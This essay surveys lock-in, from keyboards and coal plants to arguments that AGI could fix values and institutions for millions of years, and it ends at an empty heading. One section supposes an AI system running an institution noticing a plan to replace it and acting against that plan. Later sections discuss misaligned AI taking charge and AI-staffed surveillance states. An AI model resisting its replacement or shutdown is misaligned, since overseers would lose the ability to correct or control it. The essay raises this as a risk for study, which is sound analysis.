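In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard layout. Their *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) explains the flaws in a Navy study that appeared to favour Dvorak's layout. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while eighteen given further training on QWERTY started at 29 and improved by 28 per cent. But the study measured the Dvorak typists' gain from their first test to their last, and the QWERTY typists' gain from the average of their first four tests to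 the average of their last four. Using the average of the first four tests as the starting point, instead of the first test, was enough on its own to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

This undermines David's claim that the wrong keyboard won, but not his claim that early accidents decided the winner. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested the history with probability theory and electronic searches and strongly supports David and Arthur on the second claim. QWERTY can therefore have won by chance and still be about as good as its rivals.

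Laboratory evidence also counts against the idea that bad standards often win. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. However, the participants did not have to unlearn years of habit, as typists changing keyboards would.

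### When a lock-in does harm

Lock-in to a particular technology is sometimes harmless. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a person who parts her hair on the left on a whim and then does so for life. Other choices turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis call these choices regrettable, but not inefficient in any meaningful sense. They call a choice inefficient only when people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not, and they think such cases are hard to find.

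Their test suits the question of whether markets work, but it omits part of what matters to later people. Suppose people in 2100 would gain 100 from a better transport system than the one they inherit. If switching costs 60, they should switch, and they will be 60 worse off than if their ancestors had built the better system. If switching costs 150, they should keep the old system, and they will be 100 worse off. Their loss is the benefit of the better system or the cost of switching to it, whichever is smaller. It is the same whether their ancestors were careless or unlucky.

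A lock-in therefore harms later people when an earlier choice has made it expensive to switch to something that would be better for them by their own standards. Whether their ancestors wronged them also depends on what those ancestors could have foreseen and how much it would have cost to keep the alternative available.

### Power stations and the gas they leave behind

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argues that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions developed together. The United States, for example, has paid for highways with a federal fuel tax since 1956, so more driving has raised more money for roads, and more roads have encouraged driving. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues add that this system is especially likely to persist because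 its infrastructure is expensive and long-lasting.

Cars typically last about fifteen years, coal power stations about forty, and many houses a century or more. A large coal plant that opened in 2026 and emitted five million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would have emitted 200 million tonnes by the time it closed, when a child born in 2026 would be forty.

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated these "committed" emissions for the whole world. Existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of its life if owners ran it as they had in the past, and planned projects would bring the total to about 850 billion. The panel's scenarios for keeping warming to 1.5°C allowed about 510 billion tonnes.

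Committed emissions are a forecast that depends on what owners do, and owners can close a plant early. They seldom want to, even when a cleaner plant would be the better choice for a new investor. Suppose electricity costs $75 per megawatt-hour from a new coal plant and $50 from a new wind farm. A company choosing between them on cost would build the wind farm. But a company that already owns a coal plant has spent the construction money and pays only $40 for fuel and upkeep, so it keeps burning coal. A $15 tax on each megawatt-hour of coal power would raise that cost to $55 and make the wind farm cheaper.

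Unruh (2002) argues that industrial countries may need such a push from outside the system to escape carbon lock-in. In 2012 Britain produced about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal. It began taxing power stations' carbon emissions in 2013, and its last coal plant closed in September 2024. Pollution rules and the age of the plants also contributed to the closures. Britain replaced a system it had relied on for more than a century, but this did not remove the carbon dioxide the plants had already emitted. German judges based their climate order on this kind of irreversible loss.

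### The bridges of Long Island

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that built things can also carry their makers' values. Architectures of Control's *Artefacts & politics* quotes him as writing that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". His most famous example was the group of about two hundred low bridges that Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways from the 1920s onwards. Relying on a biography of Moses, Winner claimed that some had as little as nine feet of clearance so that twelve-foot buses could not pass under them. This would keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach, the public park that Moses had created.

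The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics have Artefacts* that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads, and few Black people went to Jones Beach anyway, so the bridges cannot explain their absence. The sociologist Bruno Latour (2022) offers a simpler motive for the low bridges. Moses's plans openly aimed to keep trucks off the parkways, and he built bridges of normal height over his other expressways.

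The planning historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges in 2017 and found that those on one of Moses's parkways averaged about nine feet of clearance, compared with about ten on two other parkways near New York. This is some evidence that Moses chose to build low, but a twelve-foot bus would not have fit under a ten-foot bridge either.

Joerges later wrote, in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account. The dispute over Moses's motives matters for judging Moses, but it matters much less to a bus driver in 1990, who could not use the road whatever Moses had wanted. If New York had instead banned buses by law, a later legislature could have repealed the ban quickly and at almost no cost. Removing the restriction created by the low bridges would have required rebuilding two hundred of them.

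Structures can also outlast their original purpose. Latour gives the example of the back stairs in nineteenth-century Paris apartment buildings, which architects designed to keep servants apart from the families they served. Students now climb them to reach cheap rooms. A generation that tries to build its values into physical structures may therefore leave its successors with the inconvenience but fail to pass on the values.

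### Knowing too little, then changing too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). In Arthur's model, a small subsidy would reopen the choice when A leads by 5, but nobody may know by then which technology is better.

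*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the second half of the dilemma partly to groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. American garages, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Refineries, car makers and drivers adjusted to it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

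The case also shows that early ignorance is sometimes partly a choice. In 1925 doctors warned about the lead and the US Surgeon General held a conference on it, but the government let sales resume after a short investigation. People did not know how much harm the fuel would do, but they knew enough to justify a more thorough investigation.

When a technology lasts for generations, the dilemma is divided between them. The people who introduce the technology can still change course but don't know enough about its effects, while their grandchildren know the effects but must pay far more to change it. Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct cheaply. A country that builds many small power stations, for example, can learn from the first few before it builds the rest. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work in light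 of newer concerns about accountability and public engagement. Public engagement can reveal what living people fear, but it cannot include future generations, so it is no substitute for keeping the technology easy to change.

### Replacing old systems, and replacing AI

The cost of replacing a system is a better measure of how tightly it binds later people than its age or its builders' aims. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, applies Arthur's framework to railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable as more connecting railways use it. Most railways in the American South used a gauge of five feet, about three inches wider than the northern standard. Over two days in 1886, after months of preparation, workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. Spain chose a gauge in the 1840s that is about nine inches wider than the standard in most of Europe. It still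 uses that gauge on most of its network, though most of its high-speed lines follow the European standard. Neither group of founders meant to burden anyone, but Spain would have to move its rails further and would gain less, because few lines cross the Pyrenees. A poor country would also find the same cost harder to pay than a rich one.

Writers who worry about advanced AI sometimes cite keyboards and power grids as precedents. These show that a technology can bind later people for a century although nobody intended it, so a society could become dependent on AI without choosing to be governed by it. But an AI system that helped to run an institution might also be able to notice a plan to replace it and act against that plan, which is the difference that matters most for very long lock-in. Older technologies could not do this. When Britain closed its coal plants, any resistance came from owners,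 workers and customers, whom governments could outvote, persuade or pay. Germany, for example, agreed to pay two companies 4.35 billion euros to stop generating power from brown coal. The history of these technologies is therefore no evidence of how a contest with an AI system would go.

Old infrastructure also had little effect on people's judgement. The engineers who planned the railway gauge change of 1886 did not need the old gauge to judge whether a new one would be better. If officials rely on an AI system to forecast, draft laws and compare policies, they may have to ask that system, or one much like it, whether to replace it. An AI system that decides who receives a pension also applies somebody's priorities to every case, whereas a keyboard leaves people free to write what they like. In that respect the system is more like an entrenched rule than a railway.

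A government may be able to change its AI supplier much faster than its power stations, because installing new software requires no construction. An agency whose staff can still do the work without AI might switch within weeks, but one that dismissed those staff ten years earlier would first have to train people who could tell whether the new system was any better.

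## How advanced AI could fix values and institutions for a very long time

An old law has force only while living people apply it, but some writers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this dependence. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI. The paper claims that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It does not claim that anyone is likely to do this.

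### Lock-in as lost uncertainty

On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have come to hold many different values before that time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

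This definition concerns how predictable the future has become. The philosopher Toby Ord had instead described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that one must then specify who is unable to change them. For example, a dictator may be able to abolish his secret police with one order, but if nobody expects him ever to want to, the police can be expected to remain.

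They admit as a drawback that their definition of lock-in covers both a society that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live and one that reflected for centuries, kept equal rights and would still listen to objections. Only the first seems to wrong its successors, so we can't conclude that anyone has done wrong just because a value is locked in.

### Storing values, keeping to them and defending them

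Writing lets people instruct later generations, but it preserves only a little of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo editing, for example. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood its founders' purposes and could judge cases they never imagined. This might be an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about hard cases, or an emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain).

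Digital information need not decay if it is stored in several copies. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular 0 or 1 wrong. A computer that keeps three copies and follows the majority will get it wrong about three times in a million, and one that keeps five copies about once in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent, and a single earthquake can destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

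Making the institution act on what it has stored is harder. The argument depends on developers being able to align AGI, which means building it to reliably pursue the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how. They think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough for its purposes and it could use slow, expensive methods without losing to a competitor. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

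Even aligned AI systems would have to keep learning, and new knowledge could change their values if the two are as entangled as they seem to be in people. The proposed remedy is for the institution to start up a fresh copy of the mind it first stored whenever it faces an important decision, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. It could reset systems that do routine work to a tested state at short intervals, and have systems that had learned less supervise them. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

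Voting among copies of an AI removes random drift, but not errors the copies share. If an argument convinces one copy that the founders were wrong, it will probably convinces the rest. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less-informed copies could check the better-informed ones, and that an institution sufficiently afraid of change could keep such arguments away from its systems. It could even halt philosophy, or all technological progress. The surest protection against drift is therefore to stop thinking about certain questions, but this would also most clearly wrong later people who wanted to think about them.

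The last step is to remove the threats that ended past regimes. Some fell because foreigners invaded, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Others fell because leaders died, new technologies spread new ideas, or soldiers and officials changed sides. A world government staffed by aligned AI would have no foreign enemies, and its staff would neither die nor desert. It could also afford to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. A hundredfold fall in price, which is within the range of past decades, would reduce this to about $900. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into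 space.

This step affects the dispute over whether the dead can rule. Gosseries and his critics agreed that an inherited rule lapses if all the living abandon it. But a robot police force loyal to people who died three centuries ago could enforce their rules on a population that had unanimously rejected them. Gosseries might reply that the robots would be the rulers, because they would enforce the rules. But if the robots had no aims except those the dead had given them, the population would have the same complaint.

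The authors consider the arguments about storing and defending values solid. They are less certain that an institution could keep to its values, because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could do so for millions of years on Earth, since it could let civilisation stagnate.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways in which early events could settle the distant future. One is that people might stop ageing or live on as digital copies. Jefferson's nineteen-year limit depended on a founding majority dying off, but without such deaths it might remain the majority forever. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. It is unclear how much death limits rulers today. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher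 Anders Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

New people might also stop bringing new values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. Lewis feared such designers in 1943. MacAskill adds that a dictator with this power would not need a police state, because his citizens would sincerely support him. Democracies could also fix their values this way if each generation made sure its children shared its morality.

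People could also fix their own values. A believer could make her faith immune to evidence and give herself a wish never to undo the change. Parfit's young Russian had to rely on his wife to hold him to his ideals, but someone who could edit his own preferences could make sure he never wanted the land back in middle age.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how two countries could bind themselves to a treaty. They could build their automated armies to obey it, in a way that each could verify, and never to release either country from it. The treaty might then go on binding them even after both had come to regret it.

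Other developments would remove outside pressure for change. If one country or ruler dominated the world, no rival would press for reform, and a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. A world with several powers could also be stable if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, since each power could keep whatever it held at that moment. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space among settlers could be permanent.

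A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can at first secure power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime can reach escape velocity depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long, and the regime has a 10 per cent risk of falling in each. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Even a constant risk per period requires the yearly risk to halve each time the period doubles, and the yearly risk of replacement for national constitutions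 falls far more slowly than that. The case for escape velocity therefore rests on what new technology would let rulers do, with little support from history.

MacAskill thinks some lasting effect is fairly likely. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly in ways other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Whether anything stays the same for so long

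In 2022, when MacAskill published an earlier version of his view, Hanson raised several objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots".

Organisations change partly because their members do, and Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution run by AI could restore its members to their original state. Software is a harder case. A program left untouched for twenty years usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. An institution in that position must either update its systems, which risks altering their values, or stop its surroundings from changing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a cautious institution might have to choose stagnation. Hanson's examples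 show that stability could require great sacrifices, but not that it is impossible.

Hanson also argues that the prediction depends on one power taking over the world. He thinks this might happen only if a single AI system suddenly leaps far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts. MacAskill replies that if AI makes growth accelerate, a small lead could become decisive. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as an exception, but they consider a million years long enough to matter. Without any dominant power, countries could still fix their own institutions, bind one another by treaty or hold territory that nobody could take.

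Competition remains a difficulty for these alternatives, because a country that halted its progress to protect its values would fall behind neighbours that did not. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models mathematically how values built into machines can lose out. In the model, people may adopt an AI system that limits what they can do, which makes their promises to cooperate credible. This encourages people who are willing to cooperate if others do, but it also gives selfish people a material advantage. Cooperators become a smaller share of the population, and eventually nobody uses the system. Cooperation can last if people may refuse to deal with one another. Because adoption in the model is voluntary, the result counts against lock-in through many separate choices, but not against lock-in by a power that can impose its AI on everyone.

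Values might also converge, with careful thinkers tending to reach the same moral conclusions wherever they start. Early choices would then matter much less. Finnveden and colleagues concede that this is possible, and that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could not later change themselves. With such convergence, they write, a wide range of values could last only in institutions that refuse to investigate some philosophical questions. But a ruler who wanted his values to last would have a strong reason to refuse such investigation.

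### What language models do to opinions now

Nobody has built such an institution, but a great many people already use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from what people write, then influence what people think and write. Researchers have begun to test whether this loop narrows the range of people's opinions or stops those opinions from changing.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines her own evidence with the AI's opinion, which she wrongly treats as independent. Because the AI formed its opinion partly from hers, she counts her own view twice, and the AI then learns from the result. With N − 1 people, each pass from the people to the AI and back multiplies the group's existing confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂,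 where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a false answer.

With 100 people, weights above 0.1 for both are enough for lock-in if the AI adds up its users' opinions. If it averaged them, each person would have a weight of 0.01, and (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues caution that a large number of people does not guarantee the condition, because people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group.

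They then simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and repeatedly consulted an authority that had secretly formed its view from theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. A serious weakness is that the simulated people were all copies of one model, with instructions about how far to trust the authority. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with 391 people who rated their opinions before and after reading others' comments, and found that the models were poor at simulating how people's opinions changed.

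The third part of Qiu and colleagues' study measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages, using 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models that a website had recorded over about a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence, because something else may have changed on those dates. They also measured what people brought up, not what they believed.

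An experiment with real people had a different result. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading language models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens had read balanced material on the same proposals, questioned experts and debated one another. People who discussed policy with a model tended to change their opinions in the same direction as those citizens had.

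The conversations did not make opinions more alike. The spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. In the deliberative polls, the spread had fallen by 0.13. But each conversation lasted about ten minutes, and the models did not learn from it, so the experiment did not test the loop that worries Qiu and colleagues. The six models also had very similar effects, which suggests that switching between companies may not give people much more variety.

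In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, short dialogues with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two experiments in which models with a built-in moral outlook influenced people's own. Whether such influence makes people more alike depends partly on whether the models share an outlook. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model instructed to be neutral drew groups away from extreme views. Such a model could calm a quarrel, but in 1750 it could also have weakened support for abolishing slavery, which was then an extreme view.

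The evidence of narrowing is stronger for writing than for opinions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who wrote with language models produced more similar texts, even when the models came from different companies. It also cites a finding that scientists who use these models publish more and are cited more often, while scientists as a group study fewer topics. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), concludes that the documented harms to diversity outweigh the evidence of benefits.

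Personal AI assistants could keep people stuck in their own past values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, model this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it as she changes, while its advice pulls her back towards the estimate. Suppose a woman's values move from 0 to 10 on a scale while the assistant's estimate is still at 0. At each step the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards her values, and her values move three-tenths of the way towards the estimate. If nothing else influenced her, they would meet at 2.5, and she would have lost three-quarters of the change. If the estimate moved six-tenths of the way at each step, they would meet at about 6.7.

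In the full model, people also learn from one another and from changing circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues find that strong but unchanging alignment keeps people from adapting to new conditions, and that assistants which adapt reduce this danger. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, even though both have lost touch with the world. They chose the strength of the assistant's influence rather than measuring it in real users. They also assume that every situation has a best set of values, so the model shows that people may adapt too slowly, but not that adapting would make them better.

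### What developers have put in writing

Developers already decide what values their models express, and some publish their aims. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which it expects to look misguided in parts in retrospect and intends to revise. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and to refuse to help any group, including Anthropic, seize extreme power illegitimately. It reasons that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. OpenAI has revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times since 2024. In it, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and shaped, and rules out using its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. It also forbids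 its models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

These aims address a central part of the argument for lock-in, which is that a dominant institution would be secure because its AI staff would never desert. A model that refused to help a tyrant would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers once gave. But the aims describe how a company wants its models to behave, and training may not achieve them. The company also decides when to revise the aims, and most people who use its models have no vote on the matter. If the company can remove a model's refusal to help a tyrant, the refusal protects people only while the company, or whoever controls it, wants it to. Making the refusal impossible to remove would solve that problem, but it would also lock in one of the company's own values.

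## Making openness permanent in order to prevent lock-in

A company that made its models permanently refuse to help tyrants would be locking in one value so that nobody could later lock in all the others. MacAskill calls the general problem the lock-in paradox. In the passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill argues that people can prevent a thorough lock-in of values only by locking in some institutions and ideas.

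### From free competition to fixed rules

The argument starts from a world without common rules, where values spread through conquest, migration and population growth as well as persuasion, so the values that win need not be the best ones. Some values lead their holders to build military power and eliminate rivals, and MacAskill expects these to suppress the rest over time. If nine of ten countries left their neighbours alone while the tenth conquered one neighbour every ten years, only the tenth country's values would remain after ninety years, although the other nine had wanted a world with many sets of values. If the winner also had the technology to keep its values fixed, no later generation could undo the result.

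The nine could prevent this by promising to defend one another and protect free debate. But if the promise lapses after thirty years because young people are tired of paying for it, the conqueror only has to wait. The nine therefore have a reason to make the promise permanent, which would impose their preference for a varied and open world on descendants who might want isolation or a single faith.

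Making openness permanent is not contradictory, because fixing two or three rules can leave thousands of questions open. But the argument for it depends on the empirical claim that aggressive values win unless a standing rule stops them. Germany and Japan controlled much of Europe and East Asia in 1942, yet both surrendered in 1945 to a coalition that had mostly formed after the fighting began. Such a coalition might form too late, however, if one country had a large lead in advanced AI.

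Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill as saying that people should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but that it would be better still to openly remove the risk, so that nobody has a reason to race to be first.

### Rules about outcomes and rules about revising them

Defenders of this approach argue that openness differs from other values the present might impose. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, supports promoting "meta-values", such as a willingness to explore moral questions, over any particular political, sexual or religious morality. The idea relies on distinguishing rules that set outcomes from rules about how people may revise them. For example, a law requiring everyone to be vegetarian sets an outcome, while a law allowing anyone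 to argue for or against eating meat governs only how people may try to change one.

Some of MacAskill's own proposals are on the wrong side of this line. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several of them. He favours fairly free migration, because people's moves are evidence about which societies are better to live in. The essay replies that his suggested limit on any one country's population might force the United States to halt immigration at once, and people's moves would then no longer show where they wanted to live. His comparison with antitrust law also fails, because that law forbids certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly but does not forbid being one. A rule that followed this model would forbid countries to grow by conquest or enslavement but let them grow through births and immigration, and so would be much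 closer to a rule about methods.

Free debate is the best candidate for a pure rule of revision, but it also favours some ways of life. A rule of free debate contains no religious doctrine, but it can determine whether a religion grows or shrinks. Suppose that couples in a religious community have three children on average, so that each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last before anyone leaves. Suppose also that 10 per cent of each generation leaves if the community can keep critics out, and 40 per cent leaves if its children hear every objection to the faith. The community then grows by 35 per cent per generation in the first case and shrinks by 10 per cent in the second. After five generations, it is about 4.5 times its original size if it keeps critics out and about 60 per cent of that size if it doesn't.

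A defender can answer that the 40 per cent who leave are making a choice that the closed community would have denied them. This is a good answer, but it is not neutral, because it values individual choice above a community's survival. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, another review, ties MacAskill's hopes for moral progress to liberal institutions such as free speech, free markets and religious tolerance. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the philosopher Joshua Stein accepts that openness and flexibility are controversial values that later generations may regret, but he still thinks that leaving them an open society is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

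The prudential argument for an open society does not justify making openness permanent, though. It relies on later people being able to give up an open society if they dislike it, and permanence would remove that option. A rule about revision that no one may ever revise itself locks in an outcome.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity should think for a very long time before it does anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, defines this "long reflection" as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation devotes itself to working out what is ultimately of value (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

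Ord makes the Long Reflection the second of three stages, in a passage that Hanson quotes at length in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Humanity would first make the risk of extinction or permanent collapse low and keep it low. It would then reflect on what it wants, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. Until people were confident about their broad aims, they would put off bold steps that they might be unable to undo, such as genetically improving human biology. Ord compares the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity.

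The main argument for such patience is that it would require little sacrifice. If humanity lasts a billion years, ten thousand years of thought are 0.001 per cent of its history. But the people who live through those years would make the whole sacrifice. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker points out that about 500 generations would have to give up things they wanted for people more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us.

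Stocker also thinks the stages are in an impossible order, because humanity would have to make some of its largest decisions before the reflection meant to guide them. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and whether to have one is among the questions the reflection is supposed to answer. The same is true of enhancing people's intelligence so that they reflect better, or lengthening their lives so that they see the end of the reflection.

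Hanson objects that many small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Limited cooperation between countries can prevent a few specific catastrophes, he argues, but preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Ord might reply that he wants to delay only bold steps and would let ordinary change continue. That makes the proposal much less oppressive, but people's values would then keep drifting for ten thousand years, and nobody could predict whose values the reflection would end up expressing.

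A long pause might also make people reason worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that false beliefs lead to failure in war, trade and engineering. Without these pressures, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or because believers shamed anyone who doubted them. The essay cites Japan, which largely closed itself to the outside world for more than two centuries and made no great advance as a result, at least none that the author knows of. This is weak evidence about free debate, because Japan's rulers banned Christianity and controlled foreign books. The worry is more plausible if a society also gives up growth and competition, since people who cannot become richer together have more reason to use moral arguments to fight over shares of wealth.

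### Viatopia, one month at a time

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as an intermediate stage in which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still know that a good education will keep her options open, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in the same way. He rejects utopianism, which aims at a finished design, because past utopias look dystopian to later people. He also thinks fixing urgent problems one by one is not enough, since superintelligent AI would raise many problems at once and people would need some way to rank them.

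His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He calls these "societal primary goods", after Rawls. They raise the same doubt as Kniess's generic goods, because advanced technology would be of little use to a people that wanted a quiet farming life but very useful to a conqueror. The list also includes a wide range of possible futures, and public deliberation in which better arguments win over time. A viatopia also has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This requirement leaves the lock-in paradox unresolved, because making the arrangements harder to overturn protects openness better but also binds people who want something else more tightly.

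In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with short commitments that people can renew. The country that leads in AI might pause the development of its most advanced systems for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several more, if they needed more time to think. Alternatively, once someone has built human-level AI that reliably pursues its developers' goals, the leading country could invite representatives of every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world. The constitution would cover matters such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month was too short, the representatives could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it.

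A country could plausibly pause for a month without losing its lead, whereas hardly anyone would agree today to a pause of several decades. Each decision to extend the pause would also draw on what people had learned by then. OscarD, a commenter on the proposal, argued that people who want AI to advance quickly may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope, so explaining the plan openly could make it harder to get agreement on even the first month. He still did not think the plan's supporters should hide it.

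Another commenter, Jacob Watts, questioned the comparison with lock-in escape velocity, MacAskill's term for rulers using ten secure years in power to secure the next twenty. A ruler's motives stay the same, so each period in power helps him get the next. But the delegates' motives may change while they deliberate, and Watts saw no clear reason why they should keep choosing longer deliberation. He added that if conventions do keep setting longer terms, the world is gradually being locked in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on.

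Suppose the first term lasts a month and each later term is twice as long as the one before. Ten terms would last 1,023 months, about 85 years, with only nine decisions to renew. The tenth term alone would last almost 43 years, so someone born just after it began would be middle-aged before the next decision. Monthly renewal would give people 1,022 chances to stop over the same period.

Even frequent renewal can become a habit. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for what was meant to be three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. The tax still lapses every April unless Parliament renews it, although nobody expects Parliament to refuse. But a majority that wanted to abolish it could do so within a year, which people in the middle of a 43-year term could not.

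### A power strong enough to keep the world open

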